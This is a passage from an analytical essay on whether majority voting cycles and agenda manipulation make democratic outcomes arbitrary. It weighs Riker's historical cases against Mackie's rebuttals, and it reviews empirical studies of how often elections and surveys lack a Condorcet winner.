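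Douglas would lose support whichever way he answered. Saying no would mean abandoning popular sovereignty and offending voters in Illinois, while saying yes would offend southern Democrats, whose support he needed to become president. Douglas answered that a territory could keep slavery out by refusing to pass the local laws that protected it. He kept his Senate seat, but two years later the southern wing of his party nominated Breckinridge against him. For Riker this was heresthetic, because Lincoln had found a question that divided his opponent's supporters.

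The question was clever, but it probably did not split the Democratic Party. Douglas had already fallen out with southern leaders in December 1857 by opposing the pro-slavery constitution for Kansas. The party's rules then made the division harder to settle. At the convention in Charleston, Douglas's supporters won the vote on the platform by 165 to 138, and a majority of delegates wanted him as the candidate. But nomination required two thirds, and after 57 ballots the delegates adjourned without choosing anyone. A minority could block the majority's choice without any voting cycle, as in the Senate votes on direct election.

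The Electoral College figures raise a further difficulty for Riker. If Lincoln would have won even with all the other votes going to a single opponent, he did not strictly need the Democrats to split. Riker could reply that a united party would have won over some of Lincoln's voters. According to Marquette University Law School, a single opponent who held all the other votes could have won by persuading only 2,356 Lincoln voters in Illinois and 2,962 in Indiana to switch. The split may therefore have mattered, but only if a united party would have won over enough voters in those states.

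Schofield, whose earlier theorems extended the "chaos" results, objects in *Constitutional Quandaries and Critical Elections* (2003) that Riker's account does not explain why slavery became the most important issue between 1858 and 1860. He argues that the main political conflict before then was between land and capital, and that slaveholders and free workers could belong to the same agrarian coalition because they were on the same side of that conflict.

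In Schofield's account, Lincoln broke up this coalition by persuading free workers in the North and West that *Dred Scott* threatened them too. The ruling applied to the territories, but Lincoln presented it as a sign that the South meant to extend slavery to the free states. As this belief spread through the northern electorate, civil rights became a second dimension of political conflict. Southern voters came to see the North as a tyrannical majority, which they believed justified secession.

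Riker's explanation relies on Lincoln's question at Freeport, which exposed an existing disagreement among Democrats, whereas the speeches Schofield describes changed what northern voters believed. If those voters changed their preferences because they saw a new danger, the new majority did not come simply from rearranging old preferences. It may still have rested on an exaggerated fear, but that is a question about whether Lincoln's argument was sound.

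Schofield's account also fits the scale of the Republican gains. According to Marquette University Law School, the party's share of the vote rose between 1856 and 1860 from 32 to 56 per cent in Pennsylvania and from 40 to 51 per cent in both Illinois and Indiana. Some of the new Republican voters had probably supported the third-party candidate Millard Fillmore in 1856, so persuasion about slavery need not account for the whole increase. But a split among Lincoln's opponents cannot explain it, because he won more votes than all of them combined in each of the three states.

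## The remaining cases and the claim that new issues unsettle majorities

Riker and other political scientists also reported cycles in several decisions besides those about slavery and race. Mackie disputes these in *More of Riker's cycles debunked* and *Other cycles debunked*, two chapters of *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cover all the remaining developed claims he could find in print. One of these claims is Riker's, and others come from John Blydenburgh (1971) and from Bo Bjurulf and Richard Niemi (1978), who reported three cycles in Scandinavian parliaments, the first over a hospital.

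| Decision | Who reported a cycle | Options | Mackie's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to choose the US president, 1787 | Riker | Joint ballot of the legislature, separate ballots, electors | Riker treats similar options as identical |
| Revenue Act of 1932, US House | Blydenburgh | Sales tax, income tax, excise tax | Blydenburgh confuses which options were competing and fills in rankings on weak assumptions |
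| Construction of a hospital | Bjurulf and Niemi | Rival plans | The cycle needs rankings that the votes do not show |

### Choosing the president in 1787

The Constitutional Convention returned several times to the question of who should choose the president. Riker found a cycle among three methods: a joint ballot of the two chambers of the national legislature, a separate ballot in each chamber, and a vote by electors in the states. He concluded that the convention's final decision to use electors was arbitrary, and that this method won because the faction behind it was more determined to win.

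Mackie replies that the cycle disappears once similar but distinct options are separated. Suppose majorities prefer electors named by state legislatures to a joint ballot, a joint ballot to separate ballots, and separate ballots to electors chosen by the people. These four options have a consistent order, but they look like three options in a cycle if both kinds of elector are grouped together as "electors".

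The votes of 24 August in James Madison's notes show how easily this could happen. The delegates voted seven states to four for a joint ballot over separate ballots. They then rejected electors chosen by the people, six to five, and split four to four on the idea of electors in general. A state could consistently oppose popularly chosen electors and support electors of some other kind, so the last two votes concerned different options, though they can look like a defeat and a tie for the same one.

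Mackie points out that supporters of electors overwhelmingly dominated the committee to which the Convention left the question, and he takes this as evidence against a deadlock. It also gave one side control over the proposal that came back, which may have been a form of agenda control, though the delegates could still have refused the proposal. On 5 September only the two Carolinas voted to return to a joint ballot. This result can be explained without a cycle, since some delegates may have changed their minds and others may have liked the committee's version of electors better than the earlier ones.

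### The Revenue Act of 1932

Scholars who share Riker's view often cite Blydenburgh's study of the 1932 tax bill. Blydenburgh argued that a majority of the House opposed each of the three taxes under consideration. But a majority voted for the excise tax, so he had to infer that a majority opposed it despite the vote.

Mackie traces the mistake to confusion about which options were competing with each other. A member who votes against a sales tax is comparing it with whatever would replace it, and might still prefer it to a higher income tax. Even if a majority had preferred no new tax to each of the three, that would not have been a cycle, because no new tax would have been the Condorcet winner.

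Blydenburgh's next argument used two assumptions to turn the recorded votes into complete rankings. Mackie calls one of them arbitrary and says Blydenburgh applied the other inconsistently. The cycle disappears if one either drops the arbitrary assumption or keeps it and applies the other consistently. A third argument repeats the confusion about competing options and relies on the same assumptions.

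If Mackie has described the calculation correctly, this is a strong objection, because the cycle depends on a mistake in applying Blydenburgh's own method. The objection to the hospital case is weaker. Bjurulf and Niemi had to infer some rankings, but so did Mackie when he estimated the second choices of voters in 1860. An inferred ranking can be well supported, and Mackie needs to show that theirs was not.

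### The flying club

The best evidence that someone can control a decision by controlling the agenda comes from a flying club rather than a legislature. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) explain that the club's earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members still held strong and conflicting opinions, and were to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine used their chance to shape the agenda to steer the club towards the fleet they wanted.

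Nobody can vote on a few hundred fleets one at a time, so an agenda has to divide them into groups by asking, for example, how many planes to buy before asking which kind. Each answer eliminates every fleet in the losing group. This gives the person who writes the questions a great deal of power, as a small invented example shows. Nine members are choosing between keeping their present fleet, adding a larger plane and adding another standard one:

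| Members | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Present fleet | Larger plane | Standard plane |
| 3 | Larger plane | Present fleet | Standard plane |
| 2 | Standard plane | Present fleet | Larger plane |

The present fleet beats the larger plane by 6 to 3 and the standard plane by 7 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. If the chair first asks which plane would be the better addition, and then whether to buy it, members who vote sincerely will choose the larger plane and then decide not to buy it.

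Suppose the chair instead begins by asking whether to expand the fleet. Five members' first choices involve expansion, so they vote yes and eliminate the present fleet by 5 to 4. The larger plane then beats the standard plane by 7 to 2. The club buys a plane that six of its nine members did not want, even though their preferences contain no cycle.

The two members who wanted a standard plane could have prevented this by voting against expansion, but to see the danger they had to know how the others would vote on the second question. Plott and Levine's model does not assume that voters look this far ahead. It allows for members who support the group containing their favourite, those who avoid the group containing their least favourite, and those who choose the group that seems better on average.

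Plott and Levine tested the method in laboratory committees. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), a follow-up study, says that these experiments leave "little doubt" that an agenda can be a major influence on what a committee finally chooses, with the limit that the result clearly holds when the experimenters severely restrict conversation among members. Plott and Levine also wrote that they did not yet know the range in which an agenda has such power.

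Levine and Plott (1977) observe in *Agenda Influence and its Implications* that many groups work similarly, first narrowing a large number of options and then following a fixed procedure. A committee report or the chair may do the narrowing. So the conditions are not unique to flying clubs, although the degree of secrecy may be.

Dowding criticises Mackie for omitting the club. The omission matters because, as Dowding reads him, Mackie argues that nobody has ever shown that agenda manipulation works. He accepts that politicians attempt it, but thinks professionals are too canny to fall for it.

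The flying club is a counterexample to the claim about what anyone has shown, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim about professionals. The club's members met once to decide a complicated question, whereas legislators deal with each other repeatedly, have leaders who count votes, and can ask for a different order of business. Mackie could have included the case and still argued that agenda control is rare in legislatures. He would then have had to explain which features of a legislature protect its members, which anyone designing a fair vote would also want to know.

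### Adding an option to create a cycle

Someone who cannot control the order of the votes may still be able to add an option. This possibility became central to Riker's case as he gave up his earlier claims about cycles. According to Mackie (2003), in *New dimensions*, Riker argued in 1958 that cycles were common but rarely detected. By 1982, Mackie notes in *Strategic voting and agenda control*, Riker called cycles that nobody had contrived "quite rare". He now argued that politicians create cycles on major issues by introducing new alternatives.

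Levmore gives an example of how they might try. A group is deciding whether to give $1 billion in foreign aid to Greece, Egypt or Turkey, and Egypt is the Condorcet winner. An opponent of aid to Egypt proposes a fourth option, aid to Egypt on condition that it spends the money in the United States. Egypt survives this challenge with the rankings Levmore chooses, but it would not survive with these:

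| Share of voters | Original ranking | Ranking with the new option |
|---|---|---|
| One third | Greece, Egypt, Turkey | Greece, Egypt with condition, Egypt, Turkey |
| One third | Egypt, Turkey, Greece | Egypt, Turkey, Greece, Egypt with condition |
| One third | Turkey, Egypt, Greece | Turkey, Egypt with condition, Egypt, Greece |

Nobody has changed their ranking of the three countries, but adding the option of conditional aid for Egypt has created a cycle that includes the former clear winner, unconditional aid for Egypt. One majority prefers conditional to unconditional aid for Egypt, another prefers unconditional aid for Egypt to aid for Turkey, and a third majority prefers aid for Turkey to conditional aid for Egypt.

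If this attempt had failed, the opponent could have proposed $1.2 billion instead, or a condition about cooperation against terrorism. Levmore thinks someone who keeps trying will probably divide any winning coalition eventually, unless the voters are "inhumanly homogeneous". Mackie answers that a cycle among nearly identical options does little harm, since Egypt gets the aid whether the amount is $1 billion or $1.2 billion. Levmore replies that $200 million matters to people whose priorities will go unfunded.

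Levmore has the stronger argument in this exchange. Two of the options in the table are nearly identical, but the cycle also includes Turkey, so it affects which country gets the money. His prediction that a persistent opponent will succeed is less certain, because the opponent needs to know the voters' rankings well enough to find the right option and needs a procedure that allows one proposal after another.

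### McLean's reading and the bargain of 1787

The political scientist Iain McLean takes a position between Riker's and Mackie's. He finds that none of Riker's cases shows an actual cycle, but that the main ones show politics in two dimensions, where raising another issue can break up a majority. The theorems about voting on several dimensions explain why such majorities are vulnerable, but a coalition can break up without majority preferences forming a cycle.

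McLean's example is a bargain at the Constitutional Convention. Delegates from the Deep South wanted to stop Congress from banning the import of enslaved people. New England's delegates wanted Congress to be able to regulate trade and shipping by a simple majority, while many southerners wanted a two-thirds requirement to protect their exports. The two sides agreed to protect slave imports until 1808 and to drop the two-thirds requirement.

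Madison's notes give the votes of the eleven states present. The Convention approved the protection for slave imports until 1808 by 7 to 4, with all three New England states in favour. A few days later it rejected a two-thirds requirement for trade laws by 7 to 4, and South Carolina was the only state south of Delaware to vote with the North. Suppose that these four states were trading votes and the other seven voted sincerely:

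| States | Slave imports until 1808 | Trade laws |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, Massachusetts, Connecticut | Against protection | Simple majority |
| New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware | Against protection | Simple majority |
| Virginia | Against protection | Two thirds |
| Maryland, North Carolina, South Carolina, Georgia | For protection | Two thirds |

Protection for the slave trade would have lost 7 to 4 if it had been voted on alone. Linking it to trade laws moved New England to the other side, breaking up the majority in the way McLean describes.

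These positions do not produce a cycle if each state judged the two questions separately. The combination of no protection for slave imports and trade laws by simple majority beats each of the other three combinations, because the six northern states favoured both parts. Protection for slave imports won because New England voted for it despite opposing it.

But the absence of a cycle depends on a single state. If one of the middle states had favoured the two-thirds requirement, the bargain would have reversed the majority on both questions. Each side would presumably have preferred the whole deal to losing on the question it cared about more, so a majority would have preferred the bargain to no protection with a two-thirds rule. A majority would also have preferred no protection with a two-thirds rule to no protection with a simple-majority rule, and the latter to the bargain. These preferences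 form a cycle, so Riker was right to regard vote trading as a possible source of cycles.

The count also leaves out the threat behind the bargain. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia said their states would not join the union without protection for the slave trade. If New England's delegates believed them, they may have sincerely preferred a union that protected the trade to a smaller one that did not. They would then have yielded to a threat without misrepresenting their preferences.

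### How often coalitions break up

Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who created the Voteview data on congressional roll calls, mapped members' positions from their recorded votes since 1789. They found that one or two dimensions account for most voting, and that this stable pattern broke down only twice, first after the Federalist Party collapsed in the early nineteenth century and again in the early 1850s, when slavery was splitting the Whigs.

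This is a serious problem for the idea that politicians regularly overturn majorities by raising new issues. If this were easy to do, losing parties would have done it far more often. The second breakdown supports Riker's view that slavery disrupted the existing coalitions, although a breakdown in voting patterns is not itself evidence of a cycle.

Roll calls show only how members divided on questions that reached a vote. Some of the stability may exist because leaders used their control of the agenda to keep divisive questions off the floor, as Riker said Democratic leaders did with slavery. If so, the stability would not show that the agenda was fair.

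### Cycles, manipulation and new issues

McLean's reading makes it easier to separate three claims that the debate often runs together:

| Claim | What someone must show | How it can be true without the other two |
|---|---|---|
| A majority cycle existed | Majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A at the same time | Members with cyclic preferences vote sincerely under an order that nobody chose for advantage |
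| Someone manipulated the result | A person changed the outcome by voting insincerely or arranging the choice | The chair of the invented flying club asks about expansion first |
| A new issue changed the winning coalition | Members of the old majority divided once the issue mattered | Voters learn of a new danger and sincerely change sides |

Riker's slavery cases are strongest as evidence that new issues unsettle majorities, since slavery divided the Democrats and reshaped the parties whether or not majorities ever cycled. One can accept this without accepting that votes are meaningless.

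A cycle leaves no option with a clear claim to be the majority's choice, and manipulation can hide a choice that the majority did have. A new issue need not do either. A northern Democrat who left the party over slavery in 1856 may have understood his own preferences well, and the new majority may have expressed what voters wanted once they considered a question that party leaders had avoided. The case does show that a majority's choice can depend on which questions politicians raise, but this supports Riker's later work on political strategy better than it supports his attack on populism.

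In *New dimensions*, Mackie objects that Riker must show that manipulation is frequent, harmful and impossible to remedy. Riker held that people usually cannot detect manipulation, and so relied on a few spectacular cases, above all Lincoln's election. Mackie concludes that each of Riker's examples is mistaken and that "almost every" developed and published example of a cycle has been refuted. He is right to say "almost", because the whip count for the 1956 school bill does not rule out a cycle.

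Mackie's test is fair to Riker's claim that all voting is meaningless, because a handful of manipulated decisions could not support a claim that broad. Riker also has trouble meeting the requirement of harm, since the politicians who raised slavery were forcing a decision on something that mattered enormously. The House's rejection of Powell's amendment in 1957 suggests that legislators can sometimes respond to a tactic after seeing it work.

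But the test is too demanding for a more limited version of Riker's argument. A manipulated decision about war or slavery can do lasting damage even if nothing like it happens again for a century, and the protection for slave imports lasted twenty years. People could reasonably worry about such a decision without believing that manipulation is frequent or that elections are generally uninformative.

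## How often majority cycles occur in measured preferences

Riker changed his mind about how common majority cycles are. The historical cases cannot settle the question because he and others chose them for their importance and had to guess many of the rankings. Measuring how often cycles occur requires large collections of rankings that nobody selected for looking odd. Several such collections now exist, and those from public elections contain very few cycles.

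### What random rankings would produce

Any calculation of how often cycles should occur needs an assumption about how likely each ballot is, as *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) points out. The traditional assumption is impartial culture, under which every possible ranking is equally likely for each voter and voters do not influence one another. With three options, it is as if each voter rolled a die to choose one of the six rankings. When the number of voters is very large, impartial culture gives these probabilities:

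| Options | Probability that there is no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% |
| 10 | 48.9% |

With three options, A has a 30.4 per cent chance of winning both of its contests. This is higher than the 25 per cent it would have if the contests were independent, because two of the three rankings that put A above B also put A above C, so a win in one contest makes a win in the other more likely. B and C have the same chance as A, and only one option can win both of its contests, so there is a Condorcet winner 91.2 per cent of the time.

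The probability of a cycle depends much more on the number of options than on the number of voters. With three options, it is already 5.6 per cent for three voters, not far below the figure for an electorate of millions.

### Why a slight shared tendency matters

Under impartial culture, each voter is equally likely to prefer either option in any comparison, so chance decides every contest, even in a very large electorate. If each voter instead has a 51 per cent chance of preferring A to B, a majority of 101 voters will still prefer B about 42 per cent of the time. This falls to about 2 per cent with 10,001 voters and practically zero with a million.

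If voters lean even slightly towards A over B, B over C and A over C, a large electorate will almost always rank the options in that order. This doesn't require much agreement, since 49 per cent of voters can be on the losing side of every comparison.

A large electorate makes cycles rare only if majority preferences in the population it is drawn from are not themselves cyclic. Suppose 18 per cent of a population held each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and the other three rankings split the remaining 46 per cent equally. Majorities of 51.3 per cent would then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a million voters drawn from this population would almost certainly form a cycle. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman showed in 2003 that, apart from populations like this one, any departure from impartial culture makes cycles less likely in a very large electorate. The probabilities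 in the table are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

### Ranked ballots

When Mackie published *Democracy Defended* in 2003, he had fairly few measurements to draw on. Most came from universities and professional associations, including five presidential elections of the American Psychological Association. Researchers had also used surveys to study a few national elections, such as the Dutch elections from 1982 to 1994. Gehrlein (2006) reviewed this kind of evidence in *Condorcet's Paradox* and concluded that it did not suggest cycles were widespread, although they had clearly occurred in some actual elections.

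Michel Regenwetter and three colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2006 book *Behavioral Social Choice*. They replaced theoretical assumptions about voters with preferences estimated from ballots and from national election surveys in the United States, France and Germany. *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* (2007), which Regenwetter also worked on, examined four American Psychological Association elections with five candidates each. These elections were useful because large numbers of voters ranked the candidates, probably sincerely.

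Much larger collections of ranked ballots are now available. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted how many of these elections had a Condorcet winner:

| Elections | Number | Average candidates | Average voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |

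The American figures include 28 officer elections at the American Psychological Association, all of which had a Condorcet winner. Altogether, 16 of the 1,936 elections (0.8 per cent) had no Condorcet winner. Under impartial culture, about 170 would have had none, even if every election had only three candidates. Some of the 16 may have been ties, because a standard method for choosing a winner from a cycle produced a tie in two of the Scottish elections.

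The two American cases were real cycles in the recorded ballots, but changing a few votes would have removed either one. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council election, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters had ranked Arab above Worlobah instead of below her, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson would have been the Condorcet winner if 24 voters had ranked him above Manigo instead of below her.

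Condorcet winners are less common when small groups choose among many options. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and only 73.6 per cent had a Condorcet winner. Those that did averaged 9 options and 33 ballots. The other 26 per cent include ties as well as cycles, and ties are common when few people vote, so the share with cycles is unknown.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wide range of rankings, including results from Formula 1 and the Tour de France, where the finishing order of a race can serve as a ballot. In 86 per cent of these "elections" one option beat every other, and in another 8 per cent some option lost to none but tied with at least one. In the remaining 6 per cent, every option lost to some other. These must contain a cycle, because moving repeatedly from an option to one that beats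 it eventually leads back to an earlier option.

Among rankings of cities, 35 per cent had a certain cycle. Such data are weak evidence about political opinion, but they show that cycles occur in practice as well as in theory.

### National election surveys

Most countries do not use ranked ballots, so researchers have to reconstruct rankings from surveys. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, did this for 253 elections in 59 countries, using post-election surveys from 1996 to 2021. The surveys averaged about 1,730 respondents, who rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, treated equal ratings as ties and placed any unrated party last.

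No cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. A cycle did so in only one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, and it disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the responses to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also looked for cycles lower in the rankings, among parties that could not have won. Only five of roughly 8,000 possible sets of three parties or candidates formed a cycle, while about 700 would be expected under impartial culture.

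A few earlier studies did find cycles. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard 2001) reported one in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers two at a time. Barbaro and Kurella found only two national elections in which previous research had identified a likely cycle, the Danish election of 1994 and the American election of 2016. They could not test the American case with their own data because the survey asked respondents to rate only two of the candidates.

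The main reason cycles are so rare seems to be that voters judge parties partly by their position on a left–right scale. Preferences in a large survey are almost never perfectly single-peaked, because at least one respondent usually holds each possible ranking. But cycles are unlikely as long as voters rank the middle party last less often than the parties on either side. In the 2017 Dutch survey, for example, fewer than 20 per cent of respondents ranked the centre-left party D66 below both the conservative VVD and the green party GroenLinks, so about 80 per cent had single-peaked preferences over the three.

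Most electorates were not one-dimensional. Barbaro and Kurella used factor analysis, a method for estimating how many underlying scales account for a set of ratings. Three scales were enough in 49 per cent of elections and two in another 34 per cent. The absence of cycles is compatible with the "chaos" theorems, because the surveys asked about nine parties at most, not every conceivable policy. A few parties can have a consistent majority ranking even if some policy that none of them supports would defeat them all.

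### Sampling error in close comparisons

A survey may miss a cycle that exists in the whole population, or show one that does not. To estimate this risk, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once. For 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the samples contained a cycle that ruled out a Condorcet winner. The main exceptions were Peru in 2011, with cycles in about 18 per cent of the samples, and Iceland in 2003, with about 11 per cent. Peru's cycles again disappeared after weighting. Iceland's share fell to 2 per cent when Barbaro and Kurella instead added small random amounts to the ratings, which broke most ties.

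Close contests produced few cycles. In the Dutch survey, the VVD beat GroenLinks by 376 to 368, and D66 beat the VVD by 342 to 327. Reversing both results while D66 still beat GroenLinks would create a cycle. But only 50 of the 938 respondents ranked the parties GroenLinks, VVD, D66, the order that helps to reverse both results. Most other respondents preferred the winner in at least one of the two contests, so chance was very unlikely to reverse both.

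Sampling error is more likely to hide who the Condorcet winner is than whether there is one. In the survey of Germany's 2013 election, 799 respondents preferred the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats and 772 had the opposite preference. The Social Democrats were the Condorcet winner in about a quarter of the new samples, but none contained a cycle. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, treat such error as a separate problem, because a majority in a sample can misrepresent the majority in the population. This is probably a more practical worry than cycles for anyone who wants to infer a popular will from a survey.

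The definition of a majority also affects the results. According to Barbaro and Kurella, a 2025 study by Desai and Kalandrakis of 196 parliamentary elections found that most had no party that strictly beat all the others, but every election had at least one party that no rival beat.

The lack of clear winners may arise because many people rate two parties equally, but whatever the cause, it is not evidence of cycles. The VVD's 376 supporters outnumbered GroenLinks's 368 but made up only 40 per cent of all respondents, so a rule that required more than half of all respondents would count the contest as undecided.

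### Incomplete ballots and selected cases

Many ranked ballots are incomplete. Some voters rank only their favourite, and some elections limit the number of choices, as in Minneapolis, where voters could rank only three of the five candidates. The problem is that a ballot says nothing about how the voter compares the candidates left off it. Suppose 100 voters submit these ballots:

| Voters | Ballot |
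|---|---|
| 35 | A, B, C |
| 33 | B, C, A |
| 12 | C, A, B |
| 20 | C only |

On the ballots, A beats B 47 to 33, B beats C 68 to 32, and C beats A 65 to 35, which is a cycle. If the 20 voters who ranked only C all prefer B to A, then B beats A 53 to 47 and is the Condorcet winner. If they all prefer A to B, the cycle is real, but the ballots are the same in both cases. Incomplete ballots can also hide a real cycle, so they do not bias counts of cycles in an obvious direction, but they make it hard to be sure about a case as close as Minneapolis.

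Surveys have a similar problem when respondents do not rate every party. Barbaro and Kurella replaced each missing rating with the party's median rating and repeated their analysis. This changed some Condorcet winners but did not meaningfully change the number of cycles.

Published cases give a higher rate of cycles than systematic counts. In a 2014 review, Adrian van Deemen collected studies covering 265 elections and other collective decisions, of which 25 (9.4 per cent) had no Condorcet winner. That is more than ten times the rate in the ranked ballots that Todd and Volić counted. But researchers are more likely to write about a decision if it looks odd, and journals are more likely to publish a cycle than its absence, so van Deemen's figure can't be read as the rate for elections in general. He concluded that the practical importance of cycles was still unsettled, which Barbaro and Kurella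 attribute largely to the scarcity of reliable data.

Their survey and the ballot collections remove much of this uncertainty for mass elections. They don't depend on anyone noticing a strange result, and both show cycles in around 1 per cent of elections or fewer.

### Legislatures and policy packages

Whether this rate applies to legislatures is much less clear. A legislature has far fewer voters than a national electorate, so chance differences among members can more easily outweigh a slight lean in the group's preferences. Members can also propose new options, whereas voters choose from a list that parties have already narrowed. Party discipline, however, probably makes cycles less likely by making members' preferences more orderly. No one has a collection of legislators' full rankings comparable to the ballot data, and roll calls rarely reveal those rankings, as the school aid votes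 of 1956 showed.

Policy packages are a harder test because the number of options grows so quickly. Ten yes-or-no questions can be combined in 1,024 ways. Voters may also have simple preferences about each question and still form cycles over the combinations. Suppose a town has three districts of equal size, and each wants a project that would be worth 5 to its own residents and cost the residents of each other district 2:

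| Decision | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Project 1 only | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| Projects 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | −4 |

If the town could build at most one project, building nothing would be the Condorcet winner, because two districts oppose each project. But if the town can build packages of projects, the majority preferences form a cycle. Districts 1 and 2 prefer projects 1 and 2 together to nothing, Districts 2 and 3 prefer nothing to project 1 alone, and Districts 1 and 3 prefer project 1 alone to both projects. A survey that asked residents only about single projects would miss this cycle.

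The low rates for candidates therefore refute the idea that cycles are normal in elections, but they do little to answer Riker's later argument that politicians create cycles by introducing new alternatives. Neither surveys nor ranked ballots can measure how often politicians succeed at this, because both use a fixed list of options. Mackie has to answer that argument with the historical cases and what is known about legislatures.

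### Deliberation and single-peaked preferences

Some data do exist on how ordinary citizens rank policies. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) uses data from nine deliberative polls in the United States, Britain and Australia. Organizers of a deliberative poll survey a random sample of people, invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts, and then survey them again. The participants ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues, such as how Texas utilities should meet the demand for electricity.

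Every issue had a Condorcet winner before and after the discussions. With only 13 issues, this is weak evidence that policy cycles are rare, because random rankings would produce a Condorcet winner on all of them about 9 per cent of the time.

List and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether deliberation brings preferences closer to a single line. Riker had suggested in 1982 that discussion and education might give voters a common view of the political dimension, which would guarantee a consistent majority ranking, but he expected this only on "issues of minor importance". To test this, List and colleagues looked for the ordering of the options that made the largest share of participants' rankings single-peaked, and compared that share before and after the weekend of deliberation.

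It rose by an average of 10.1 percentage points, but the increase depended on how much public attention the issue had already received:

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 48.6% | +14.1 points |
| Moderate | 3 | 30.8% | +11.6 points |
| High | 3 | 75.1% | −0.6 points |

The shares before deliberation are not directly comparable between issues with three options and issues with four. Some ordering of the options will always fit at least two thirds of strict rankings when there are three, but only a third is guaranteed when there are four. List and colleagues adjusted for this and found the same pattern of change. The largest increase, from 51.5 to 80.3 per cent, was on tax sharing among towns around New Haven, Connecticut, where the options had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. The three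 issues with high attention were the future of the British monarchy, Australia's choice of head of state and the expansion of New Haven's airport.

To examine whether participants had simply copied the views of politicians they liked, List and colleagues divided them by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end, on the ten issues where this was possible. The share with single-peaked preferences rose by an average of 14.7 points among the better informed and 5.2 points among the rest. On the three issues with high attention, it rose by 8.1 points among the better informed and fell by 10.6 among the rest. These results favour learning over imitation, though people who scored well may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the weekend.

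An experiment in New Haven provides stronger evidence that the discussions caused the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed tax sharing first. On tax sharing, most or all of each group's increase came around the time it discussed the subject.

Participants' agreement about the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. Deliberation could still reduce the risk of cycles by leading people to see an issue in the same terms. In New Haven, for instance, people could increasingly see the question as one of sharing more or less tax revenue between towns, while still disagreeing about how much.

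A majority cycle is less likely when most preferences are single-peaked, but it is still possible. Suppose 49 per cent of voters rank three options A, B, C, another 49 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 2 per cent rank them C, A, B. Ninety-eight per cent of these preferences are single-peaked on the line A, B, C, yet majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a cycle requires two large groups of almost equal size, so it should be uncommon. No issue in the polls had a cycle that kept any option from winning before deliberation, so the polls could not show deliberation removing one. Six of the nine polls also concerned Texas utilities, so the 13 issues are less varied than one might expect from their number.

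The Condorcet winner changed on eight of the 13 issues. In Australia, for example, the winner before the weekend was a republic with a directly elected president, and afterward it was one with a president appointed by parliament. There was a clear majority choice both times, so the absence of a cycle does not settle which one should count as what the people wanted.

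## Whether disagreement between voting rules makes results arbitrary

Nearly all the elections in the ballot collections had a Condorcet winner, but this shows what the voters wanted only if pairwise majority voting is the right way to combine their rankings. Riker's first premise was that fair voting rules can pick different winners from the same profile, and that there is no reason to treat any one of them as the right rule. The earlier example with 21 voters shows that such disagreement can happen. How much this supports Riker's case depends on how often the rules disagree when applied to real voters' rankings, and on whether there are good reasons to prefer one rule to another.

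### How often the rules disagree

Many voting rules differ only in what they do when there is no Condorcet winner. Holliday and Pacuit discuss several such rules in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2021) and defend one of their own. All of these rules would have picked the same winner in at least 1,920 of the 1,936 elections that Todd and Volić counted, because those elections had a Condorcet winner.

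Plurality rule, the Borda count and instant-runoff voting can all reject a Condorcet winner. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and counts each ballot for the highest-ranked candidate still in the race. Holliday and Pacuit give three examples in which the leading candidate seems to have been less popular with a majority than some rival:

| Vote | Leading candidate | Evidence that a majority preferred a rival |
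|---|---|---|
| US presidential election in Florida, 2000 | George W. Bush, under plurality rule | Most of Ralph Nader's voters probably preferred Al Gore to Bush |
| Mayor of Burlington, Vermont, 2009 | Bob Kiss, under instant-runoff voting | On the ranked ballots, Andy Montroll beat every other candidate one to one |
| National poll on the Republican nomination, March 2016 | Donald Trump, with 30% of first choices | 56 or 57% preferred each of three rivals to Trump |

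Only the Burlington example is based on ranked ballots. The Florida example depends on an inference about Nader's voters, and the 2016 poll had no question on how respondents ranked the three rivals against each other. All three were chosen because the rules disagreed, so they cannot show how often this happens.

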